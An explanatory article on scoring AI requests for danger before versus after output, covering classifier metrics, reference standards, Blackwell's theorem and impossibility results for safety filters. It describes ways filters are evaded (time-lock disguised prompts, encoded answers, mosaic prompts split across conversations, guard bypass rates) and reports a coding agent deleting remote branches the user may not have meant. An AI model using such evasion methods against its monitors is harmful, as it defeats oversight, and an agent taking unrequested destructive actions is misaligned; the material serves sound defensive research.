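# Predicting the danger of an AI request before seeing the output

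## What is being predicted, and when

Companies that run AI systems check them for danger while people are using them. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on text that respond to a user's request (the prompt) by producing an answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. Some are agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files and browse the web. Companies can check the prompt before the model has produced anything, a command that an agent has proposed but not yet run, a half-written answer, or the finished text.

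An ex ante score is an estimate of danger made before the output exists or before a planned action runs. An ex post judgment is made after seeing the output or the action's result. Acting on an ex ante score can prevent the harm altogether, but an ex post judgment rests on more evidence. How accurate an ex ante score can be, and whether it could ever be more accurate than an ex post judgment, depends on which danger it estimates and how people later determine whether that danger was real.

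### One request and one agent task

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password.

When the question arrives, only its wording is available. A prompt classifier, a model that labels a request as dangerous or harmless from the request alone, would probably flag it. The label would be the same whichever chatbot was about to answer. Google advises developers to use such input filters for content they don't want an application to handle, including attempts to get around its policies.

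The model then begins its answer. In the example, one model first declines to help with someone else's network, then addresses a user locked out of their own. Another opens with "Sure!" and starts listing steps. A reader can tell the two answers apart after a few words. Once the answer is complete, a response classifier can label it. If the classifier reads the answer together with the whole conversation before it, it is called an exchange classifier. Many of these classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests or answers for safety. Meta's Llama Guard is a common one. The real-world outcome comes last. The user may get into the network, find that the steps fail, or never try them, and the chatbot's operator usually has no way to learn which happened.

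Mishra and colleagues put the stages before that last one on a single scale, k, which is the number of response tokens available to the check. The prompt is p and the response is r. At k = 0, the check has only p and yields an ex ante score. When k equals the length of r, it yields an ex post judgment. At values in between, the check monitors a partial answer, which is neither fully ex ante nor fully ex post. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) works at k = 1, using the model's internal activations just after its first token to forecast whether the finished answer will be harmful.

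An agent's task has one more stage, the planned action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches" (disused lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In auto mode, a classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve each step, and it evaluates such a command before it runs. Anthropic says auto mode would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible.

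A prompt classifier has nothing to flag here, because the request is innocent and the danger comes from the agent's plan. The planned action doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between before and after, because the command is already fully written but hasn't run. A check at this point happens before the deletion but can still examine the agent's whole proposal. *OSGuard* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its guard receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed step, and labels the step allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Some actions don't need such a check. Anthropic, for example, lets edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because a person can review them later through version control.

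### Three things called danger

"Danger" can mean that a request asks for something harmful, that an answer supplies it, or that harm follows. The question in the Wi-Fi example is a request for help with an intrusion, regardless of the answer. An answer that lists steps is harmful even if the steps fail and hurt nobody. A refusal is safe, so a harmful request can get a safe answer, as nearly all of them did in the data that Mishra and colleagues collected.

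The datasets used to score classifiers follow this split. *GLiGuard* (2026) tests its guard model on five benchmarks for harmful prompts and four for harmful responses. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, is on both lists, so a high score "on HarmBench" may refer to either task. The true labels in a prompt benchmark concern only the request, so a classifier could score perfectly and still predict poorly what a particular model will answer.

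Calling an answer harmful can mean either that the model did what the request asked or that the output could cause harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates these as instruction compliance and harmful consequence. In one of its cases, a model asked for fake news wrote a plainly joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A check that only searches for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, though a person might well decide that it could not harm anyone. The human labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety judges, used a compliance standard under which malicious code could count as harmful even if it would not run.

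Harm in the world also varies in severity. Standard engineering vocabulary defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Electropedia, 2013). A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels estimates at most the probability. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also graded past coding sessions on severity, from 0 for a reversible change on the user's own machine, through 7 for an action such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible damage across a company. A separate scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to distinguish a deletion the user ordered from one the agent decided on itself.

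### When a judgment is made, and who or what makes it

Psychologists have long compared two ways of turning facts into a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as human judgment based on informal contemplation, sometimes after discussion with others, and the mechanical method as a formal, algorithmic procedure such as an equation. Neither definition specifies when the prediction is made. People confuse how a prediction is made with when it is made because early checks on AI systems are often automatic, while the reviewer who reads the finished text is often a person. But humans and algorithms are each used both before and after the output is written.

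| | Fixed procedure (mechanical prediction) | Person (clinical judgment) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the output or action | A prompt classifier flags the Wi-Fi question | A user reads the proposed branch deletion and approves or rejects it |
| After the output or action | A response classifier labels the finished Wi-Fi answer | An annotator reads the finished answer and decides whether it is harmful |

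If a study compares a prompt classifier with a person reading finished answers, both the timing and the method differ, so the result cannot show which one explains a difference in performance. Informative comparisons change only one. Mishra and colleagues isolated timing by giving the same classifiers the prompt alone and then the prompt with the response. Anthropic isolated method by comparing its classifier with 1,053 paid testers on dangerous commands that had not yet run. That experiment leaves open whether either would have done better after seeing the result.

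The table classes guard models as mechanical because a guard model with fixed weights, instructions and cutoff applies the same computation to every case, even though nobody could write that computation out as a rule. Despite its name, an "LLM judge," a general-purpose language model that researchers prompt to rate an answer, is mechanical in the same sense. Mechanical methods can still give inconsistent ratings. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that the language and style of a text can affect how consistent a judge's ratings are, and that different judges often disagree about the same output. Judges had more trouble with advice in regulated fields such as finance than with overt content such as violence.

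### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a check processes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are truly dangerous. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall, the share of dangerous cases the check catches, is 40 of 50, or 80%. The ten it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 60 of 950, or about 6%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, is 40 of 100, or 40%. Medical writers use "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for 100% minus the false positive rate.

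The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, and they can give opposite impressions of the same check. This check wrongly flags only about one in sixteen harmless users, yet most of its alarms are false because harmless users far outnumber harmful ones. Accuracy, the share of all cases labeled correctly, is also misleading. This check is 93% accurate, but a check that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

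Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the cutoff above which cases are flagged. A strict cutoff might flag 25 requests, 20 of them dangerous, for a recall of 40% and a precision of 80%. A loose one might flag 300, 48 of them dangerous, for a recall of 96% and a precision of 16%. Plotting precision against recall for every possible cutoff gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC. A perfect ranking scores 1. Random guessing scores the base rate, which is 0.05 in this example and about 0.036 on the test set of Mishra and colleagues, where 3.56% of the prompt-response pairs are harmful. An AUPRC of 0.4 is therefore well above chance when danger is this rare, but below chance when half the cases are dangerous. Some studies instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single cutoff, which is 0.53 for the table above.

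### The reference standard

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing which 50 requests were dangerous. Medical researchers call the source of that knowledge the reference standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, applied without regard to the new test's result.

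In AI safety, the usual stand-in is a verdict on the finished answer, usually made by a machine. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Classifiers judged the answers in 39 papers, LLM judges in 35 and human annotators in 13, with some overlap. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses an ensemble of models and checks it against human ratings of a small percentage of responses. Mishra and colleagues compared one LLM judge with two people on 1,050 pairs, then had it label their whole collection. Wang and colleagues used three judge models and kept only the answers on which all three agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but probably removes the hardest cases, and the FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it is.

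When an LLM judge's verdict on the output is the standard, a score assigned before the output can at best match that verdict. Suppose a prompt classifier flags a request and the judge clears the answer, but a specialist would have recognized working instructions in it. The benchmark records a false positive even though the classifier was right. A score that reproduced all of the judge's mistakes would look perfect. More generally, according to the FDA's guidance, a new test will agree poorly with the method it is compared with if the new test is better, and also if it is simply bad. No statistical method can tell these two cases apart.

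An imperfect reference standard can greatly distort a test's measured accuracy. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) simulated a new test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, measured against a reference with 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity, in a population where 30% had the disease. The new test's measured sensitivity was well below its true value. With these settings, 300 of every 1,000 people are ill, and the reference finds 240 of them but also marks 210 healthy people as ill. If the two tests err independently, the new test correctly clears 189 of those 210, but each correct result counts as a miss, which lowers its apparent sensitivity to about 53%.

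Shared errors have the opposite effect, because two tests can agree when both are wrong. A forecaster trained on a judge's labels, as *ForeSight* is, could easily learn the judge's mistakes and be scored as correct for repeating them. The correction formulas that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues examined failed when the two tests' errors were substantially correlated.

This matters mainly because verdicts on finished answers are not reliably correct. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers, and all eight agreed on 928 of them. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had labeled harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges performed, on average, only slightly better than chance on answers produced under attack. The sample was hard because it contained only answers that another automated judge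 had already rated harmful. Human annotators also disagree. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103.

To show that an early score is more accurate than a late verdict, researchers need a third standard that favors neither. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, call it a "fair umpire." It can be imperfect, but it should settle the cases where the two tests disagree. It can draw on consequences, such as how patients fare and whether they respond to treatment. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software that detects blood clots in the lungs, used roughly this method. Where the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, two physicians reviewed the scans, and a third settled any remaining dispute. However, the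 reviewers could see both earlier verdicts, and the study assumed that the verdicts were correct whenever they agreed. The FDA cautions that resolving only the disagreements can show which test is right more often but not by how much. Measuring the difference requires checking a sample of the agreed cases as well. There is little formal guidance even in medicine. White, Langendam and colleagues, in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies and found 13 that dealt with the question.

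For AI systems, the person who judges the outcome could be a security engineer who tests whether the Wi-Fi instructions work, or the colleague whose branches the agent deleted. Outcomes are easier to check for agent tasks, because a deletion leaves a trace and a chatbot's answer often does not. Anthropic's data only partly provide this kind of check. Its 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone or something flagged it afterward, so some labels rest on an early human judgment and others on a later judgment. The severity grades for past sessions come closer to measuring consequences, but a model assigned them, and only to sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged.

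## What seeing the output adds in theory

A person who has read a request and its answer knows at least as much as one who has read only the request. The statistician David Blackwell formalized this idea in a theorem in the early 1950s. The theorem is the main theoretical reason to expect judgments made after seeing the output to be more accurate than scores assigned beforehand. That expectation could fail when the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

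### Comparing sources of information

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of evidence is better than another for every possible decision-maker. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sets out the modern version. A decision-maker is unsure about some state of the world, θ, such as whether an answer is harmful. They see a signal, s, and choose an action, a, such as allowing or blocking the answer. Each pair of action and state has a payoff, u(a, θ). The value of the signal is

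V(s) = E[max_a E(u(a, θ) | s)] − max_a E[u(a, θ)]

or the average payoff from choosing the best action after seeing each signal, minus the payoff from the best single action chosen without it. One signal is more informative than another if its value is at least as high for every set of payoffs and every prior belief about θ.

Blackwell proved that this happens exactly when the less informative signal is a "garbling" of the other, meaning that someone with the better signal could produce the worse one by adding noise or discarding part of it, without knowing the state. Each signal can be written as a table of probabilities, with one row per state and one column per possible observation. Table P is a garbling of table Q if QM = P for some matrix M with no negative entries and rows that sum to 1.

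The prompt alone is a garbling of the prompt plus the answer, because anyone can get it by deleting the answer. A judge who sees both can therefore copy any policy based on the prompt, and an ideal judge will depart from that policy only when the answer gives a reason to. On average, such a judge does at least as well as one who sees only the prompt, but may do worse in a particular case, such as when a harmless answer looks alarming. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) studies decision-makers who have no single prior belief and prepare for the worst case. Its condition for ranking information also requires a matrix that turns one table into the other, but the matrix's entries may be negative. Every garbling meets this looser condition, so the prompt plus the answer still ranks at least as high as the prompt alone.

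The theorem does not favor the answer alone over the prompt alone. Suppose a chatbot replies, "Yes, you can take them together." The reply is harmless if the user asked about two vitamins and possibly fatal if they asked about two drugs that interact. Nobody can recover the question by deleting or scrambling part of the reply, so the prompt is not a garbling of the answer. Liang notes that most pairs of signals cannot be ranked in Blackwell's sense. For those pairs, which signal is more useful depends on the decision. The argument therefore supports using an exchange classifier instead of a prompt classifier, but not a response classifier that reads only the answer.

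Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two states, such as harmful and harmless, comparing safety checks requires only their rates of false positives and false negatives. One check is at least as informative as another if its recall is at least as high at every false positive rate. If one has higher recall at low false positive rates and the other at high ones, neither is better for every purpose.

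### Chance, costs and a worked example

Before a model answers, some of the uncertainty about its response comes from chance. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a deterministic procedure that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The system then draws each token at random from those probabilities, so the response to a fixed prompt is random, and two runs can diverge at the first word.

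A forecaster who knew everything about the model might calculate that a certain prompt produces a harmful answer 10% of the time. Before sampling begins, 10% is then the best possible score, because no study of the prompt could reveal which runs will be harmful. How much real models vary from one sample to the next is an empirical question. An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the likeliest token, but a forecaster might then have to do most of the model's computation to learn what it will write. The randomness doesn't matter if "danger" refers only to what the request asks for.

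How much this uncertainty matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If letting a harmful answer through counts as a loss of 5 units and blocking a harmless one counts as a loss of 1, the expected losses per request for the prompt above are as follows.

| Policy | Harmful answers let through | Harmless answers blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Block every answer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
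| Follow an output judge with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| Follow an output judge with 20% recall and a 50% false positive rate | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The best policy based on the prompt alone is to allow every answer, which gives a loss of 0.50. The accurate judge reduces this loss by 86%. No prompt score could match that, because even acting on the exact probability gives a loss of 0.50. The poor judge raises the loss to 0.85.

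This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which concerns the best use of a signal, because obeying the poor judge is a bad use of one. About 4% of the answers this judge flags are harmful, compared with 15% of those it passes. Blocking an answer is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above one in six, or about 17%, where both kinds of mistake have the same expected loss. Both groups are below that threshold, so an operator who knew the judge's error rates would ignore its verdicts and allow every answer, for an expected loss of 0.50. Doing the opposite of what the judge recommends would be worse, at 0.55.

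The poor judge's verdicts contain some information, but they have no value for this decision. Liang gives another example. A person must guess which of two equally likely states is true, using a signal that is right three-quarters of the time. A second, independent signal of the same quality doesn't improve the guess. If the two signals agree, the person keeps the original guess, and if they disagree, the two states are equally likely again. According to *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), economists have derived general conditions under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value. A weak check on the output can easily provide some information and still have no value for the decision.

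### When an early score can win

The simplest reason an early score can beat one based on the output is that the operator trusts a bad judge. In the example, following a judge is better than allowing everything only if its recall is more than 1.8 times its false positive rate. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers is worth following even if it flags almost half of the harmless ones, but a judge that catches 20% can flag no more than about 11%. Judges can also be biased. If a polite tone or a disclaimer makes a judge more lenient, reading the answer adds a source of error that a prompt classifier doesn't have. An ideal judge would correct for this, but a real one may not.

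Even the accurate judge isn't worth consulting on every prompt. Let q be the chance that a prompt leads to a harmful answer, and suppose the judge's error rates are the same for all prompts. The expected loss is 5q from allowing the answer, 1 − q from blocking the prompt, and 0.5q + 0.02(1 − q) from following the judge. Following the judge gives the lowest loss only when q is between about 0.4% and 66%. Below that range, the loss from its false alarms is greater than the harm it prevents. Above it, the loss from the harmful answers it misses is greater than the loss from refusing the request. If q is 95%, the expected loss is 0.05 from blocking the prompt and 0.476 from following the judge. A judge that took the prompt's high risk into account would also block these answers, so the early score would lead to the same decision without the answer being generated.

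Reading each answer and making the user wait narrow the range further. If together they added a loss of 0.05 units, the accurate judge would be the best choice only for q between about 1.5% and 63%. Counting the computation used to generate an answer that the judge may reject would lower the upper limit again. These burdens also limit how good a practical judge can be. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, observe that very large guard models would add substantial delay and expense, which is partly why most are much smaller than the models they check.

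Waiting for the output can also leave the judge with fewer options. In Blackwell's framework, the signal arrives before the decision. But if a chatbot displays its answer word by word, a verdict on the complete text arrives after the user has read it. A verdict on the result of an agent's irreversible action also comes too late to prevent the harm. In these cases, Blackwell's theorem does not establish whether it is better to decide earlier with less information or later with fewer options.

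### Judging an answer by its meaning

Blackwell's ideal judge also has unlimited time to work out what a text implies. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens without that assumption. It studies filters that decide by meaning, such as a rule against instructions for illegal activity, and contrasts them with filters that search for fixed patterns, such as banned words.

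One argument from Glukhov and colleagues concerns text that contains computer programs. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior falls in a permitted class. This applies equally to programs in prompts and programs in answers, so it gives neither check an advantage. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem remains hard. A filter could still be right about most programs, because the theorem only rules out one that is right about all of them.

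Glukhov and colleagues' other main result applies to real systems with limited text lengths, but only to filters that see the answer alone. It assumes that the model can rewrite its output in any code the user specifies, and that the user may know how to reverse a code the filter doesn't know. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded harmful one. Because the filter can't tell the two apart, it has to allow everything or nothing. They note that the language models of 2023 often made mistakes when transforming text, though software tools could make them more reliable.

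This strict result does not apply to a filter that reads the input and the output together. That fits Blackwell's theorem, because the request may contain the information needed to interpret the answer. A filter that reads both can still fail, because the request may include a program whose behavior is hard to predict.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts," in which a user divides a harmful task into innocent parts, asks for each in a separate conversation, and combines the answers. An ideal judge who saw only one conversation at a time could correctly pass each of them. The method isn't always practical, because the user must know how to divide the task and put the parts together. An early score has no advantage here, because it is based on even less of the same conversation. Better evidence would have to come from the user's other conversations. Glukhov and colleagues recommend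 treating the whole issue as a computer security problem, with tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball and colleagues asked whether a filter can protect a model that has much more computing power than the filter. Their main theorem is about prompt filters and assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a long series of steps to solve, and using many processors doesn't help much. The best-known version, from 1996, relies on repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by the product of two secret primes. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to solving it, but cryptographers have decades of experience with the assumption.

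The theorem starts with any language model and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. It proves that there exist a modified model and a source of disguised prompts with three properties:

- The disguised prompts lead the modified model to give harmful answers.
- The modified model behaves like the original on almost all of the harmless prompts.
- No filter that runs much faster than the modified model can reliably distinguish the disguised prompts from the harmless ones.

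A filter that rejected every prompt would block the disguised ones, but it would be useless. The prompt contains all the information needed to recognize the danger, but the filter lacks the computing time to extract it, which the modified model has. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of this result for any filter with a realistic amount of computing time, including filters that run longer than the model. Those versions require the model to share a secret key with malicious users or publish a key for them to use.

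Under the main theorem, a check on the output can succeed even when every sufficiently fast check on the prompt fails. When the modified model receives a disguised prompt, its answers have nearly the same statistical distribution as the original model's answers to the undisguised harmful request. A response classifier that recognizes those answers as harmful would catch them in either case.

Ball and colleagues therefore treat output filters separately. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize in a finished text, so their theorem covers cases where it is hard to recognize, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The filter receives both the prompt and the answer and may run for longer than the model. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure of harm, which represents effects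 in the world. Again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist, Ball and colleagues prove that for any model there is a modified model and a measure of harm for which the modified model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs.

The proof uses a measure of harm chosen to fit the modified model. It shows that undetectable harms of this kind are possible, but gives no reason to think that familiar ones, such as working instructions for an intrusion, are among them. It also doesn't make an early score any better. If a text's harm is too hard to compute from the text, the remaining evidence is what happens when someone acts on it. Ball and colleagues conclude that observing those consequences is sometimes the only way to judge an output.

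In their 2026 version, Ball and colleagues compare this result with that of Glukhov and colleagues. The coded-answer argument requires the model and the user to share a secret that the filter lacks. The time-lock construction doesn't, because the recipient can recover the hidden content by computing for long enough.

### What the theorems imply for filters in use

The theorems are narrower than the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which suggests a conclusion about every protected system. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the notes from an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, who co-authored the theorems, explains that the malicious model is a newly built wrapper around an honest one. The prompt theorem does not imply that attackers can already get past the filter on a particular deployed model.

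A result that holds only for some models is still enough for some purposes. Ball and colleagues consider an outside body, such as a regulator, that imposes a filter on models whose internal workings it cannot inspect. Such a filter would have to work for every model, so one counterexample rules out any guarantee. By contrast, a company that filters a model it trained itself can examine the model and needs the filter to work only for that one. Ball and colleagues respond to the objection that their models are contrived by citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million, which exploited a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed a theoretical curiosity. This precedent is a reason to take the possibility of such models seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

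The prompt theorem also applies only when the gap in computing power between the filter and the model is large. It rules out filters whose running time grows more slowly than a certain power of the model's running time, with an exponent below 1, so it does not cover a filter that always takes a tenth as long as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although attackers might fool that filter too, and its developers would have to make sure it was safe.

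Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known attack prompts through two existing guard models. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts and Google's ShieldGemma let through 79%. Disguising the prompts raised Llama Guard's figure to between 66% and 88%, depending on the method, while ShieldGemma's ranged from 78% to 92%. Llama Guard's increase is what one would expect from the theory when a model can decode text that its filter cannot, though the experiment doesn't test the theorem's cryptographic construction.

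Each guard model then checked the answers to the undisguised prompts it had let through. Llama Guard passed 59% to 67% of these answers, depending on the model that wrote them, and ShieldGemma passed 83% to 90%. Each guard checked only answers to prompts it had already failed to flag, and the rates include any harmless answers that passed, so the higher rates do not show that checking answers is less effective than checking prompts.

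## Rare dangers, thresholds and missing outcomes

Every prompt in the guard-model test by Ball and colleagues was an attack, so the test could not measure how often either guard raises false alarms. In ordinary use, almost all requests are harmless, and false alarms limit what an operator can do with an early score.

### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged request is dangerous. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Dangerous requests that the check flags make up a share πr of all traffic, and harmless requests that it flags make up a share (1 − π)f. Therefore

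precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a prompt classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. For every million requests, it flags 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore a little under 2%, since only 95 of the roughly 5,095 flagged requests are dangerous.

Equivalently, a flag multiplies the odds of danger by r/f, which is 190 here, raising them from 1:9,999 to about 1:53. For a flag to be right more often than wrong, r/f would have to exceed 9,999. With 95% recall, that means fewer than one false alarm per 10,500 harmless requests. Better recall would barely help, because a classifier that caught all 100 dangerous requests would still have a precision of about 2%.

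A second check on the flagged requests helps much more. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 86 dangerous and 50 harmless requests remain. Precision rises to about 63%, but overall recall falls from 95% to 85.5%. This arrangement is called a cascade. The second check handles only about 5,100 requests per million, so even a slow, expensive one is practical.

The 63% precision depends on the second check's errors being independent of the first's. Many of the first check's false alarms will be harmless questions that look dangerous, such as a chemistry student asking about a toxic compound, and the second check may wrongly flag them too. If the second check flagged 20% of these false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain and precision would be only 8%.

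*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes filters built for Anthropic's Claude models, provides some evidence on shared errors. It compares classifiers on jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. Two guard models' scores correlated more strongly with each other than one guard's scores did with those of a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. Combining the probe with a guard model also stopped more attacks than combining the two guards. Pairing two checks that work differently is therefore probably better than pairing two similar ones, though results on attacks don't show how often both checks would flag the same harmless request.

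### Earlier work in psychology and computer security

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone. They found most tests in the clinical literature difficult or impossible to evaluate this way.

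When a condition is rare, someone who knows only the base rate makes the fewest mistakes by always guessing that it is absent. Compared with that policy, a test gains a correct decision for each true flag and loses one for each false flag. It is more accurate only if πr is greater than (1 − π)f, which means its precision is above 50%. The prompt classifier in the example makes about 5,005 mistakes per million requests, while never flagging anything makes 100. The classifier would break even only if about one request in 190 were dangerous. Adding the second check reduces the total to about 65 mistakes, which is better than never flagging.

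In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the same reasoning to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines log a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of only 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%.

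Lowering that detector's recall to 70% reduces its precision only to 58%, while raising its false positive rate tenfold reduces its precision to 17%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how effective such a system can be. He doubted this would improve, because faster computers would produce more harmless records without a matching rise in attacks.

Precision also affects how people treat an alarm. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He also repeated security lore that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when false alarms have made the staff lax.

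The workload alone can make human review impractical. On a service with 100 million requests a day, the prompt classifier in the example would raise about 500,000 false alarms daily. At one minute each, reading them would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing content.

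### How common danger is in live traffic

The base rate of 100 per million is realistic for at least one kind of sensitive message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The shares of weekly users were higher: about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI made these estimates from real traffic, using detailed definitions that outside mental health experts had reviewed. The figures concern users who may be in danger themselves, so they don't measure how many people ask for help with harming others.

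OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such estimates. The reason is that a detection system reports its flag rate, which is πr + (1 − π)f. The prompt classifier in the example flags about 0.51% of requests when only 0.01% are dangerous. An operator who knows r and f can work backward:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

But the correction is fragile when danger is much rarer than false alarms. If the operator believed that f was 0.49% instead of 0.50%, the estimated base rate would double to 0.02%. At 0.51%, the estimate would be slightly below zero.

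Cunningham and colleagues' weapons filter flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during a month-long silent trial, in which it scored requests without blocking any. The same caution applies to this figure, which includes false alarms and leaves out whatever the filter missed.

Having people read the flagged cases removes the false alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a review. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything they had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read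 the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served legitimate or harmful ends.

The 62 transcripts amount to about one for every two million exchanges, although a transcript can contain several exchanges. Contractors doing paid work probably behave differently from the public. Reading only the flagged transcripts can't show how many dangerous ones the scan missed.

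A search can miss cases before any classifier is involved. Anthropic (2026) reports that it first found three incidents from cybersecurity evaluations in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts. It had used an AI agent to find the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but the agent missed a set that contained a fourth incident. After finding that incident, Anthropic broadened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These were mostly tests and internal work, so they don't give a rate for ordinary users either.

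Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The reasons for bans include using Claude from an unsupported region, and readers can't work out what share of requests was dangerous from a count of accounts.

The share of malicious prompts in benchmarks is far higher than any of these figures. In Mishra and colleagues' collection, 53% of the prompts are labeled malicious. The following table applies the example's 95% recall and 0.5% false positive rate to different base rates.

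| Source of the base rate | Base rate | True flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts, Mishra and colleagues | 53% | 503,500 | 2,350 | 99.5% |
| Harmful answers, Mishra and colleagues | 3.56% | 33,820 | 4,822 | 87.5% |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, OpenAI | 0.05% | 475 | 4,998 | 8.7% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI | 0.01% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

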